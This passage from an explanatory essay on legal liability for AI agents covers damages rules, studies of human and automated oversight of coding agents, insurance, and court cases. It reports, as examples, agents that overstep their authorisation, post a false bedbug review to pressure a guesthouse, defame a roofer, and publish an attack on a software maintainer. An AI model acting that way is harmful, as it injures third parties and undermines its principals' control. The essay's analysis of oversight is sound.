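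Their analysis separates measures that only prevent wrongs from measures that make wrongs easier to discover. For an AI agent, strict liability encourages preventive measures such as a spending cap or a narrow access token, but it may discourage detailed logs and audits, which make wrongs easier to discover. Monitoring may also change an AI agent's behaviour less than a broker's, because recording calls works partly by making brokers afraid of being caught. A log prevents harm only if someone uses it to stop the agent or correct its settings.

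Suppose the letting agency's light oversight includes a full log, and that victims can prove 80 per cent of their losses with the log but only 40 per cent without it. With no oversight, the agency expects to pay $400,000 in damages. With light oversight, it expects to spend $150,000 on oversight and pay $320,000 in damages, a total of $470,000. It therefore chooses no oversight, even under the enterprise-risk rule. If the log did not help victims prove their losses, the total with light oversight would be only $310,000.

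Requiring victims to prove that the agent behaved unreasonably may add to the problem. Kraakman describes a model by C. Y. Cyrus Chu and Yingyi Qian in which a principal that is liable only for its agent's negligence has a strong reason to withhold evidence of that negligence. Holding the principal liable whether or not the agent was negligent weakens this reason but does not remove it, because records may still show that the agent caused the harm.

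The agency also has a reason to keep quiet after an accident. If an audit reveals that the agent leaked tenants' details last month, reporting the leak cannot undo it and may bring claims that would otherwise never arise. But if the agency stays quiet, the tenants find out too late to protect themselves by changing their bank accounts.

### Would lower damages for good oversight help?

One remedy is to reward businesses that supervise their agents. Arlen and Kraakman compare several ways of doing this. The table applies simplified versions of them to the letting agency, with the same chances of proof but without the $50,000 monitor. The last column shows whether the deployment worth $450,000, which society would be better off without, goes ahead.

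| Remedy | Cost with no oversight | Cost with light oversight and logs | Choice | Does the $450,000 deployment go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $400,000 | $470,000 | None | Yes, with no oversight |
| Victims cannot use the logs | $400,000 | $310,000 | Light | Yes |
| Half damages for good oversight | $400,000 | $310,000 | Light | Yes |
| Double damages for bad oversight | $800,000 | $470,000 | Light | No |
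| Damages raised to offset unproved claims | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | Light | No |

Barring the logs from court makes the agency willing to keep them, but it harms the victims. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had some version of this rule for companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman dislike it because it hides evidence that would help punish wrongdoers. The drawback is at least as serious for AI agents, since the log may be the only way to find out what happened.

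Halving damages for good oversight produces the same figures and has similar faults. It encourages light oversight but still lets the harmful deployment go ahead. It can also remove the agency's reason to do more than the court requires. At an 80 per cent chance of proof, the $50,000 monitor would save the agency $80,000 under ordinary damages but only $40,000 under halved damages, so the agency would not buy it unless the court counted it as part of good oversight.

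Doubling damages for bad oversight works better, because a careful business still pays ordinary damages. But it only narrowly stops the harmful deployment. If the agency added the monitor, the agency's yearly cost would fall to $440,000 and it would go ahead with the deployment, because a fifth of the harm would still go unproved.

Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend that even a firm with good oversight pay the harm divided by the probability of discovery, and that other firms pay more. In the example, a victim with an 80 per cent chance of proof would receive 1.25 times her loss, and one with a 40 per cent chance would receive 2.5 times. The agency then expects to pay for all the harm whether or not it keeps records, so it has no reason to avoid keeping them. They would also require a firm to investigate and report wrongs to qualify for the lower amount, which addresses the temptation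 to keep a leak quiet.

This is harder in private lawsuits than in the table. A judge would have to estimate how many victims never sue, and some claimants would receive more than they lost while others received nothing. Large multiples may also bankrupt a small deployer. Arlen and Kraakman leave aside whether such awards would make victims careless or encourage weak claims. A court would also have to decide what good oversight is, which brings back some of the uncertainty of negligence. Mistakes matter less than under negligence, though, because a business whose oversight the court wrongly approves still has to pay for the harm it causes.

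Yao favours a simpler measure, holding missing logs against whoever controlled the logging. If a court's presumption from a missing log raised the chance of proof from 40 to 80 per cent, having no oversight would cost the agency $800,000, the same as under double damages. Victims would receive ordinary compensation, and nobody would have to calculate a damages multiple.

But a victim can ask for a company's logs only if she knows which company to sue. *How to Count AIs* points out that people who create or use AI agents will, other things being equal, prefer agents whose actions are hard to trace to them. An untraceable agent would save the letting agency as much as the sealed one would, under either theory. Holding missing logs against a deployer will therefore work much better if agents must also identify whom they work for.

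## Does liability in practice produce better oversight?

The letting agency chose its oversight by comparing invented costs, and real businesses may respond to liability less neatly. Nobody appears to have measured whether businesses supervise their AI agents better when they are liable for the harm those agents do. The closest evidence comes from older industries where the law increased liability, and from recent tests of how well people check what agents do.

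### Moving dangerous work to small firms

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied workplace hazards that make people ill long after exposure. The damages can be enormous, and a company has years to arrange to avoid paying them. For instance, it can outsource the dangerous part of production to a small company with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins analysed the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980. As Brooks (2002) reports in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, they concluded that the incentive to evade liability had raised the number of small corporations by roughly 20 per cent.

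That is a large effect to attribute to liability, since much else changed in American industry in those years. The study also counted companies rather than accidents, so it is evidence that firms moved dangerous work, but not that the work became less safe.

Brooks describes a finding by James Rebitzer that bears more directly on the control theory. Large petrochemical companies commonly left the safety training and supervision of some workers to contractors, although the companies were often better placed to do it. Employer liability had encouraged them to delegate this work, an example of the autonomy paradox in a human workforce.

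### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

Brooks's own study found the opposite response. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the liability of ships' owners and operators and let coastal states raise it further. Most of those states set no upper limit. Many people in the industry predicted that the big oil companies would stop carrying oil themselves and leave it to shipowners with rusty vessels and nothing to lose.

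Brooks checked this against US Army Corps of Engineers records for roughly the 20 largest oil companies. From 1982 to 1989 they carried between 27 and 29 per cent of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States. Their share jumped to 62.2 per cent in 1990 and reached 66.7 per cent in 1996. In the United Kingdom, where the law had not changed in this way, the amount they carried by tanker rose by 12 per cent in 1990, compared with the American increase of 114 per cent, and fell back the next year.

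Brooks's explanation is that the oil companies could not be sure of escaping liability by hiring a carrier. A carrier with few assets takes less care, and if it causes a spill, a court might make the oil company pay whatever the carrier cannot. In his numerical example, hiring a carrier that can pay only half the damage is worthwhile as long as the oil company's chance of having to pay the rest is below 70 per cent. If the damage doubles, that threshold falls to about 57 per cent. Higher liability therefore discourages contracting out, provided there is some chance that the company will still be held liable.

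The jump is suspiciously sudden, though. The companies' share of American tanker capacity stayed at about 31 per cent until 1991, so they must have been operating ships that others owned, unless the records changed. Many also moved their shipping into subsidiaries, often with unrelated names, as when Exxon's shipping business became Sea-River. Brooks counts these subsidiaries as part of the parent company. A company could therefore keep control of its tankers while trying to limit its potential losses.

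Oversight does seem to have improved. Oil companies that still hired independent tankers began to inspect them thoroughly and demand higher standards. By Brooks's figures, tankers and barges spilled an average of about 3.8 million gallons a year from 1980 to 1988, and about 0.8 million from 1991 to 1996. Liability can't explain the whole decline, because the Act also phased in a double-hull requirement and less oil moved by water.

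*Accidents Waiting to Happen* offers a better test of whether liability prevents accidents, because it compares toxic releases across American states and over time as their pollution laws changed. It found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, after allowing for the possibility that pollution influences which states adopt strict liability. The effect depended on firm size. Small firms, which had less to lose, may have specialised in riskier processes.

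Together, these studies suggest that companies respond to liability, but that their response depends heavily on whether they can escape it. This favours the enterprise-risk theory over a rule that a business can avoid by giving up control. The finding applies best to AI agents whose harm is obvious and easy to trace, such as one that deletes a customer's database. A tenant who loses a flat because an agent confused her with someone else may never find out whom to blame, much like the worker who falls ill 20 years later.

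An oil company could also make its ships safer by inspecting them, but the evidence on whether a business can make an AI agent safer by monitoring it is less encouraging.

### How well do people check an agent's work?

Most oversight of AI agents still consists of people checking what the agent has done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, which found that 74 per cent of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation. The best data on how such checking works come from programming, where software records each approval.

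Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission requests switched off.

Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working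 on their own projects and had little to lose. People protecting a real business might do better, but they would have to do much better for this kind of approval to be a serious safeguard.

Reviewers also approve AI agents' work more readily as the months pass. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the latest tenth, while their detailed comments fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality, and some of the extra trust was deserved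 if the agents improved.

People who look carefully can still miss a great deal. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. The faulty code passed the basic tests provided, and the participants knew those tests did not cover everything. They fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Better programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience of using AI agents did not.

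Dissanayake and colleagues offer a little indirect evidence on whether the threat of liability would make reviewers more alert. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had turned out, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Practice may explain part of the rise. An obvious failure also seemed to sharpen attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The numbers are small, but they give some reason to doubt that an occasional lawsuit would keep a reviewer alert through months of routine approvals.

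Better displays may not solve the problem either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people used it to judge whether the agent's answers were right. Their accuracy was 77 per cent, compared with 73 per cent with the ordinary display, a difference of two answers out of 48. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident about it than they had been with the ordinary display. A business that bought such a tool in good faith might overestimate how much safer it had become.

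### Automated checks

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second AI system check each action and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic ran it on the same 1,053 commands the testers had seen.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automated check stopped 937 commands, or 89 per cent. Adding the human reviewer would have raised the total to 943. At least for commands like these, a business that already had the automated check would have gained almost nothing by also paying someone to review the requests.

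Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the sessions were not a random sample, an AI model graded them, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. Anthropic also sells the product, although it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

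The check does much worse on some tasks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ambiguous tasks where the agent could easily do more than its user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went too far. Almost any checker would recognise a command to wipe a disk as dangerous, but whether it is wrong to delete a file may depend on whose file it is. Much of the harm that agents do to outsiders probably depends on context in the same way. For example, a checker could not tell from the command alone that the letting agency's agent was about to report the wrong tenant for fraud.

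### Approval is a poor measure of control

These results count against any rule that measures control by how much a principal supervises. Alice, the landlord who approves every change her heating agent makes, looks like the most careful of the three, but she may prevent very little harm if she approves by habit. Ben reads the logs only once a week, but his agent cannot go outside the temperature range he set, even when he is asleep.

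Counting approvals would also treat a user in auto mode the same as one who has switched off all checks. Neither approves individual commands, but auto mode has an automated check that stopped most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. A court could treat turning on that check as exercising control. It would then be judging a single decision the principal made in advance, which is close to asking what the principal had the power to do.

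When courts base liability on signs of supervision, they can discourage companies from supervising. Brooks mentions a 1972 case in which a Washington State court held that Standard Oil could be liable for the negligence of its independent contractors, largely because it had given them safety manuals. A company that reads such a decision may conclude that it is legally safer not to hand out manuals. Similarly, a deployer of an AI agent might avoid writing detailed instructions or keeping a reviewer, in case either makes it appear to be in control.

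The evidence favours the right-to-control version of the theory. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People apparently use their judgement when an agent presents a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones. Principals can therefore prevent harm, but mostly when they choose an agent, set its limits and approve its plans. A court that applied the control theory, or considered whether a deployer had been negligent, would learn more from those decisions than from a record of individual permission approvals.

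### What liability can still change

Even where oversight works well, some harm gets past it. In Anthropic's experiment, 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both the person and the automated check. Liability would probably achieve little if it only made people watch their agents more closely. But a business that expects to pay for the remaining harm also has reason to reconsider which agent it uses, what the agent can access and how many tasks to give it.

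The choice of agent can matter even when two products look equally good. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A deployer that pays for both the reviewers and the accidents has a reason to check how much review an agent needs before buying it. Oil companies similarly inspected tankers before hiring them, because they could not watch every captain on every voyage.

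Limits on an agent's permissions, such as a spending cap, do not depend on anyone's attention, so unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they work as well after 50 requests as after one.

The enterprise-risk theory has most to add on the number of deployments, because better checks also encourage people to use agents more. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more code submissions. If an automated check halves the harm per task and a business then runs three times as many tasks, outsiders suffer 50 per cent more harm than before, even though a court that looked only at the quality of the oversight would see an improvement.

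## Who is the principal, and should individuals answer like businesses?

A court must decide who the principal is before it can hold the principal liable under either theory. With an AI agent, several parties can each argue that the agent was working for one of the others.

The travel company offers an AI company's agent on its website. This time, a customer tells the agent to get his deposit back from a guesthouse in Lisbon. When the guesthouse refuses, the agent posts a review falsely claiming that the rooms have bedbugs, and the guesthouse loses €20,000 in bookings. In this example, nobody was careless, and a human employee who posted the review would have committed a tort.

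| | AI company | Travel company | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the agent | Designs, updates and can withdraw it | Sets its permissions and can switch it off | Sets the goal and can interrupt the task |
| Gain from the agent | A licence fee | More bookings and lower staff costs | Perhaps his deposit |

### Three possible principals

Lior describes two ways to identify the principal. Under the first, which she finds in Israel's agency statute, the principal is whoever sent the agent on its mission, in this case the customer. Under the second, which she finds in American law, it is whoever is best able to monitor, supervise and guide the agent. She prefers the second partly because AI agents usually provide a continuing service rather than carry out a single mission. The second test points to the travel company, which could have kept the agent off review sites. It may also point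 to the AI company, if better training would have stopped the agent from lying.

One of Lior's examples is a security robot that ran over an infant at a shopping mall. If the mall owned the robot, chose its route and could monitor it, the mall would probably be the principal. If the designer already knew of the fault and had not updated the software, Lior would hold both the mall and the designer liable.

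Lior expects control to move from designers to operators as AI agents become common. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) predicts that responsibility will move the other way, and would leave most liability with the user only at the lowest two of five levels of autonomy. Both could be right, since a company may become better at configuring its agents while making fewer decisions itself. Lior therefore opposes naming the principal in advance by statute. Her approach suits the variety of products, but the guesthouse owner would have to find out what three parties could do before knowing whom to sue.

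Under the enterprise-risk theory, liability depends on whose activity the false review belongs to. Untrue statements are a characteristic risk of supplying agents that write and post online, and also of running an automated refund service. Sykes's measure of enterprise causation does not distinguish between the two companies, because the fraction is close to 1 for both: this review would almost certainly not have appeared if either company had been absent.

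The theory does sometimes single out one party. Huberman borrows an example of a car whose software experiments with saving energy. The car starts its engine in a garage to recharge the battery, and the fumes kill a passenger. He thinks the death may fall outside the risks of driving, the car's assigned task. But it is arguably a characteristic risk of designing cars that experiment, so the manufacturer could still be liable.

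### Whose employee is the algorithm?

Diamantis combines the two theories in *Employed Algorithms*. He writes that some companies are automating work to limit their liability, because existing rules assume companies act through human beings. He would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, as it would be for harm caused by a human employee.

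The control requirement excludes a hotel that benefits from bookings made through the travel agent but has no say in how the agent works. The benefit requirement excludes a regulator that has some control, because it can order a shutdown, but earns nothing from the agent. The travel company meets both requirements, and the AI company probably does too if its licence fees count as a substantial benefit.

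The four powers over an algorithm that Diamantis lists suggest that he defines control as the ability to intervene, so a company could not escape the test by leaving its algorithm alone. The test still has a gap when one company has control and another benefits. If the travel company buys an agent it cannot adjust, it benefits without much control, while the AI company has control but receives only the price. The test should count that price as a benefit, since buyers pay it for the work the agent does. Otherwise, neither company might count as the agent's employer.

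The test applies only to corporations, so it does not cover the customer. Huberman's account could, because it leaves open whether the deployers are the machine's users or owners, or its "distributors", the companies that design, make and sell it.

The argument for treating users as the principal is that the machine does their tasks and pursues their goals. To its manufacturer, the machine is a product and performs no particular task. On the other side, designers give machines their tendencies or, in the philosopher Deborah Johnson's words, "poise them to behave in certain ways". Holding distributors liable would also change the law less, because courts already hold manufacturers liable for defective products. Huberman says the choice should depend on policy, including prevention, innovation and compensation for victims.

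In the guesthouse case, the first argument shows whom the agent was acting for, and the second helps explain why the task went wrong, but neither is a reason to release the other party from liability.

### Two employers of one worker

*AI Agents are not ready* argues that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. But human workers can also answer to more than one business, and courts have found a way to handle those cases.

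In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), one firm had supplied a fitter and his assistant to work under another firm's foreman, installing air conditioning in an English factory. The assistant crawled through a duct, which collapsed and hit a sprinkler, flooding the factory. The Court of Appeal held both firms vicariously liable for his mistake, although English lawyers had long assumed that only one employer could be liable for a worker's mistake.

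The judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice May considered who was entitled, and in theory obliged, to stop Strang, and concluded that both the fitter and the foreman were. Lord Justice Rix thought control important but asked more broadly whether Strang was so much a part of both firms' work, business or organisation that it was just for them to share liability. May's reasoning fits the control theory, while Rix's is closer to the enterprise-risk theory.

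Neither firm was at fault, so each had to bear half the loss. Under the same approach, the guesthouse could collect its €20,000 from either company, and the company that paid could recover €10,000 from the other. Lior would similarly make all the relevant principals jointly and severally liable, meaning a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Joint liability spares the guesthouse a dispute about which company had more control and protects it if one of them cannot pay.

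An equal split is crude, and May himself thought that two employers would seldom have equal control. Another possibility is to divide the loss by fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* notes that a 2026 Colorado law does this for developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases. But this method can't divide the loss when neither company was careless.

Juries may also divide fault badly when software is involved. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as mock jurors, and 36 per cent of them put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault. Some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where jurors had blamed the system, depending on the method of counting. Real jurors hear evidence and discuss it, so they may do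 better than people reading short scenarios online. Still, a rule that names the principals in advance would leave less room for such errors.

### When a contract moves the loss

The travel company and the AI company can agree to split losses differently through an indemnity, a promise by one party to reimburse another for a loss. If preventing false reviews would cost the AI company €5,000 a year and the travel company €15,000, both could gain by having the AI company bear the losses and charge a higher fee.

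*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* leaves the division of liability between developer and deployer to contract law, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. Interface is less optimistic, saying that businesses further down the supply chain often bear an unfair share because they have little bargaining power. A travel agency with four staff will probably have to accept the AI company's standard terms, even if they leave the loss with the party less able to prevent it.

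An indemnity, like the bargains between employers and employees that Sykes analyses, is worth very little if the party that gave it cannot pay. The guesthouse never signed the contract, so it can still sue whichever companies the law makes liable.

### A household with an email agent

Individuals have even less power to negotiate. Suppose Maria lets an AI agent answer her routine email, after testing it and limiting it to people in her address book. A friend asks whether she knows a good roofer. The agent confuses two firms with similar names and wrongly replies that one took a deposit and disappeared. That firm loses a $30,000 job.

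Under the right-to-control version of the control theory, Maria is much like a business, since she can restrict the agent or disconnect it. The enterprise-risk theory applies less clearly to her, because a household is not obviously an enterprise. She makes no profit from the agent, but the Supreme Court of Canada has held a non-profit children's home liable. A better reason to treat her differently from a business is that she cannot spread the loss across customers and has little ability to inspect the agent.

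**Full liability.** The roofer has lost the same amount whether the email came from a household or a company, and he had no say in Maria's decision to use an agent. In TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, a discussion of an argument by the security expert Bruce Schneier, one contributor says that whoever deployed an agent should answer for what it does. Otherwise its misbehaviour may have no legal or financial consequences. Individuals' agents can also do a lot of damage. One person, not a company, was apparently behind the coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer.

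*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) warns that users could face liability for faults they could not reasonably have detected or prevented, such as a hidden weakness in code that an agent wrote. *How to Count AIs* adds that where nobody could in practice have prevented the harm, making the human pay deters nothing and may seem unfair. The claim about deterrence goes a little too far in Maria's case, because liability might lead her to stop letting the agent send email. But she would be deciding with almost no idea how often the agent makes mistakes.

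The size of a single loss is a more serious problem. Suppose one household in 10,000 causes a $30,000 loss in this way each year, an average cost of $3 per household. A company with 10,000 similar agents would expect about one claim a year and could plan for it. Maria would pay nothing almost every year, but a single claim could take her savings.

If users were **liable only for fault**, Maria would pay if she had ignored a warning or given the agent far more access than it needed. This rule would encourage precautions she can understand. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that negligence claims against users may become more relevant as the dangers of AI agents become better known. Because Maria was careful, the roofer would recover nothing from her.

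**Liability for the developer.** The developer could cover the average loss by adding $3 a year to each subscription. It also sees mistakes across all its customers and can correct them for everyone at once. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that a developer whose design hides what an agent's helpers are doing should not be able to escape liability by arguing that the user failed to step in.

Careful users would then subsidise reckless ones, unless the developer charged more for wider permissions. A developer that gives its model away has no subscription price to raise and cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

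For ordinary consumer products, it seems best for the developer to pay for the agent's mistakes and the user to pay for her own carelessness. Selling email agents to the public is the developer's enterprise, and Maria is one of its customers. This argument is less convincing when a user removes the product's limits or runs many agents. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems but does not decide who pays damages, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from its definition of a deployer. Liability would probably be better based on what the user allowed the agent to do, since a hobby project can hurt as many people as a small business.

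### What happens when someone lends a car?

Private individuals can be vicariously liable without running a business, as in some motor accident cases. In *Ormrod v Crosville Motor Services Ltd* (1953), a car owner's friend was driving the car from Birkenhead to Monte Carlo, with the owner's suitcase in it, so that the two could go on holiday together in Switzerland. The owner was liable for the friend's negligent driving because the journey was partly for the owner's purposes.

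English courts later refused to go much further. In *Launchbury v Morgans*, a husband took out his wife's car on an evening when he had been drinking. It crashed, killing him and severely injuring his passengers. The Court of Appeal held the wife liable in 1971. Lord Denning relied on her being insured, while Lord Justice Megaw thought judges should not speculate about insurance. The House of Lords reversed the decision in 1972. Lord Wilberforce, as quoted by the Supreme Court of Jamaica, said that for the owner to be liable, the driver must have been using the car "for the owner's purposes, under delegation of a task or duty".

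New York makes vehicle owners liable more often. *Negligence in use or operation of vehicle attributable to owner* (New York State Senate) makes an owner liable for the negligence of anyone driving with the owner's permission, whether "in the business of such owner or otherwise". According to the New York Appellate Digest, the legislature first passed such a rule in 1924 because the common law was harsh on victims when an owner had merely allowed someone else to drive. PropertyCasualty360's *Updating NY statute and restoring liability protection for vehicle owners* (2022) says the rule is also meant to make owners careful about whom they lend to.

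Maria's agent is closer to the friend with the suitcase than to a borrower, because it was answering her email for her. If courts extended the English rule to software, she would probably be liable. If her brother used her account to run an errand of his own, she would be liable only under a rule like New York's.

The comparison is imperfect because Maria can judge a friend's driving more easily than she can judge an AI agent, and an injured person can also sue the driver. A company that keeps ownership of a product may be liable as well. Under a Tasmanian traffic law, the High Court of Australia held that the party hiring out a vehicle under a hire-purchase agreement had "permitted" the hirer to drive it and was therefore liable for an accident. A developer that rents out an agent by subscription is in a somewhat similar position, but unlike a car finance company, it can usually change how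 its product behaves.

### Can insurance solve the problem?

Making car owners liable is easier to accept because most of them have insurance. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, suggest that compulsory insurance for AI developers or deployers could similarly guarantee victims some compensation. Insurers could charge less for systems that meet safety standards. Maria cannot tell which agents are reliable, but she would notice if one cost twice as much to insure.

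Interface recommends a feature of Britain's rules for self-driving cars, where the insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whichever company was responsible. In the guesthouse case, the guesthouse would have its money before the two companies and their insurers had to argue about who controlled the agent.

Lior answers the common objection that insured people stop being careful by arguing that insurers can prevent this with measures such as higher premiums, limits on cover and deductibles (the part of each loss that the customer pays). She also warns that some policies cover vicarious liability but not a principal's own "primary" liability for acts that the law attributes to it. Since software cannot itself be liable, a court might classify the principal's liability as primary, and the policy might then pay nothing. A law that creates vicarious liability for AI agents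 should specify which kind it is.

Many insurers are now trying to avoid these risks. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary business policies used to cover losses from AI because they did not exclude AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The exclusions define generative AI to cover any system that learns from data and can produce text or code, which includes most current AI agents.

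In *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Jergler (2026) describes three versions of the AI exclusion. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that normally includes defamation. Under that exclusion, the travel company would have no cover for the bedbug review. A lawyer told Jergler that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

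Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one faulty model can cause the same loss for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 households and expects an average of 100 claims a year, each for $3,000. If the mistakes are unrelated, it will pay roughly $300,000 every year. If they come from a bad software update that occurs about once in 20 years and affects 2,000 households, the yearly average is the same, but the insurer must pay $6 million at once.

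The insurance market has not settled how to treat AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

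Some companies see an opportunity in the gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million. It wants to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. An insurer like this could lose its own money if it monitored the agents poorly.

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. Developers would probably be easier to start with than households, because there are far fewer of them and they can correct the faults that produce thousands of claims at once.

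## Which theory have courts and legislatures followed so far?

Courts have decided few cases on liability for AI agents, and no court appears to have held a careful business vicariously liable for a tort committed by its AI agent. Judges and public authorities have mostly treated what an AI system does as the company's own act, or considered whether the company was careless. Both the control and enterprise risk theories have had some influence on the cases, laws and proposals so far, though they are seldom named.

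### A chatbot's promise and a search engine's summary

In 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death. According to Air Canada's chatbot, passengers could claim the cheaper bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Air Canada's actual policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

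Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, recalls Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, for which the airline was responsible. On that view there was only one party, so Air Canada had nobody else to be vicariously liable for. Diamantis similarly thinks that a company acts through its software. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, so this is a case of direct liability and doesn't support either theory.

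The tribunal found carelessness on little evidence. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied mainly on the contradiction between the chatbot and the policy page. If other courts infer carelessness this easily, negligence could become almost as strict as vicarious liability. But a company that produced good test records might still win, and other courts need not follow a small-claims decision. Moffatt was also a customer relying on the airline's information, unlike the shopkeeper whose stock the heating agent ruined.

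In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI-written search summaries. According to Schneier, the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. It described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". That is close to the language of enterprise risk, since writing summaries is Google's activity and will inevitably produce some false ones. But the court may have meant only that the words were Google's own rather than those of the websites it summarised. A publisher is directly liable for its own false statements, so on this narrower reading the ruling does not depend on a theory of risk. This reading would not help the shopkeeper either, because a heating agent does not publish anything.

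American law also distinguishes a company's own words from other people's. Section 230, part of a 1996 statute, protects internet companies from liability for information that someone else provides. Schneier thinks AI summaries differ from ordinary search results because the AI rewrites its sources. He calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the real number is probably lower, but even a small fraction of that number would make false summaries a predictable result of the business. An Ontario court may rule on one such summary, which falsely identified the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender and led him to sue Google.

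### Was Workday the employers' agent?

*Mobley v. Workday* is the American case that relies most directly on agency. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not his employer.

In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, let the main claims proceed. American discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and she thought Workday could be an agent because employers had allegedly delegated to it part of their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes the screening tool itself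 as the alleged agent. But Lin did not have to decide whether software can be an agent, because Workday is a company and can be one under ordinary law.

The claim also differs from vicarious liability because Mobley wants the agent to pay for its own part in the employers' decisions, whereas a vicariously liable principal pays for its agent's wrong. Lin's reasoning depends on what job the employers delegated, not on how closely they supervised it. Dalley's argument that people are responsible because they choose to use an agent is closer to Lin's reasoning than the control theory or the enterprise-risk theory is.

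Workday's defence relies much more on control. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer switches on and configures the three disputed features, and that more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. The employers could answer that they did not design the features. If a court accepted both arguments, it might conclude that nobody had enough control to be liable.

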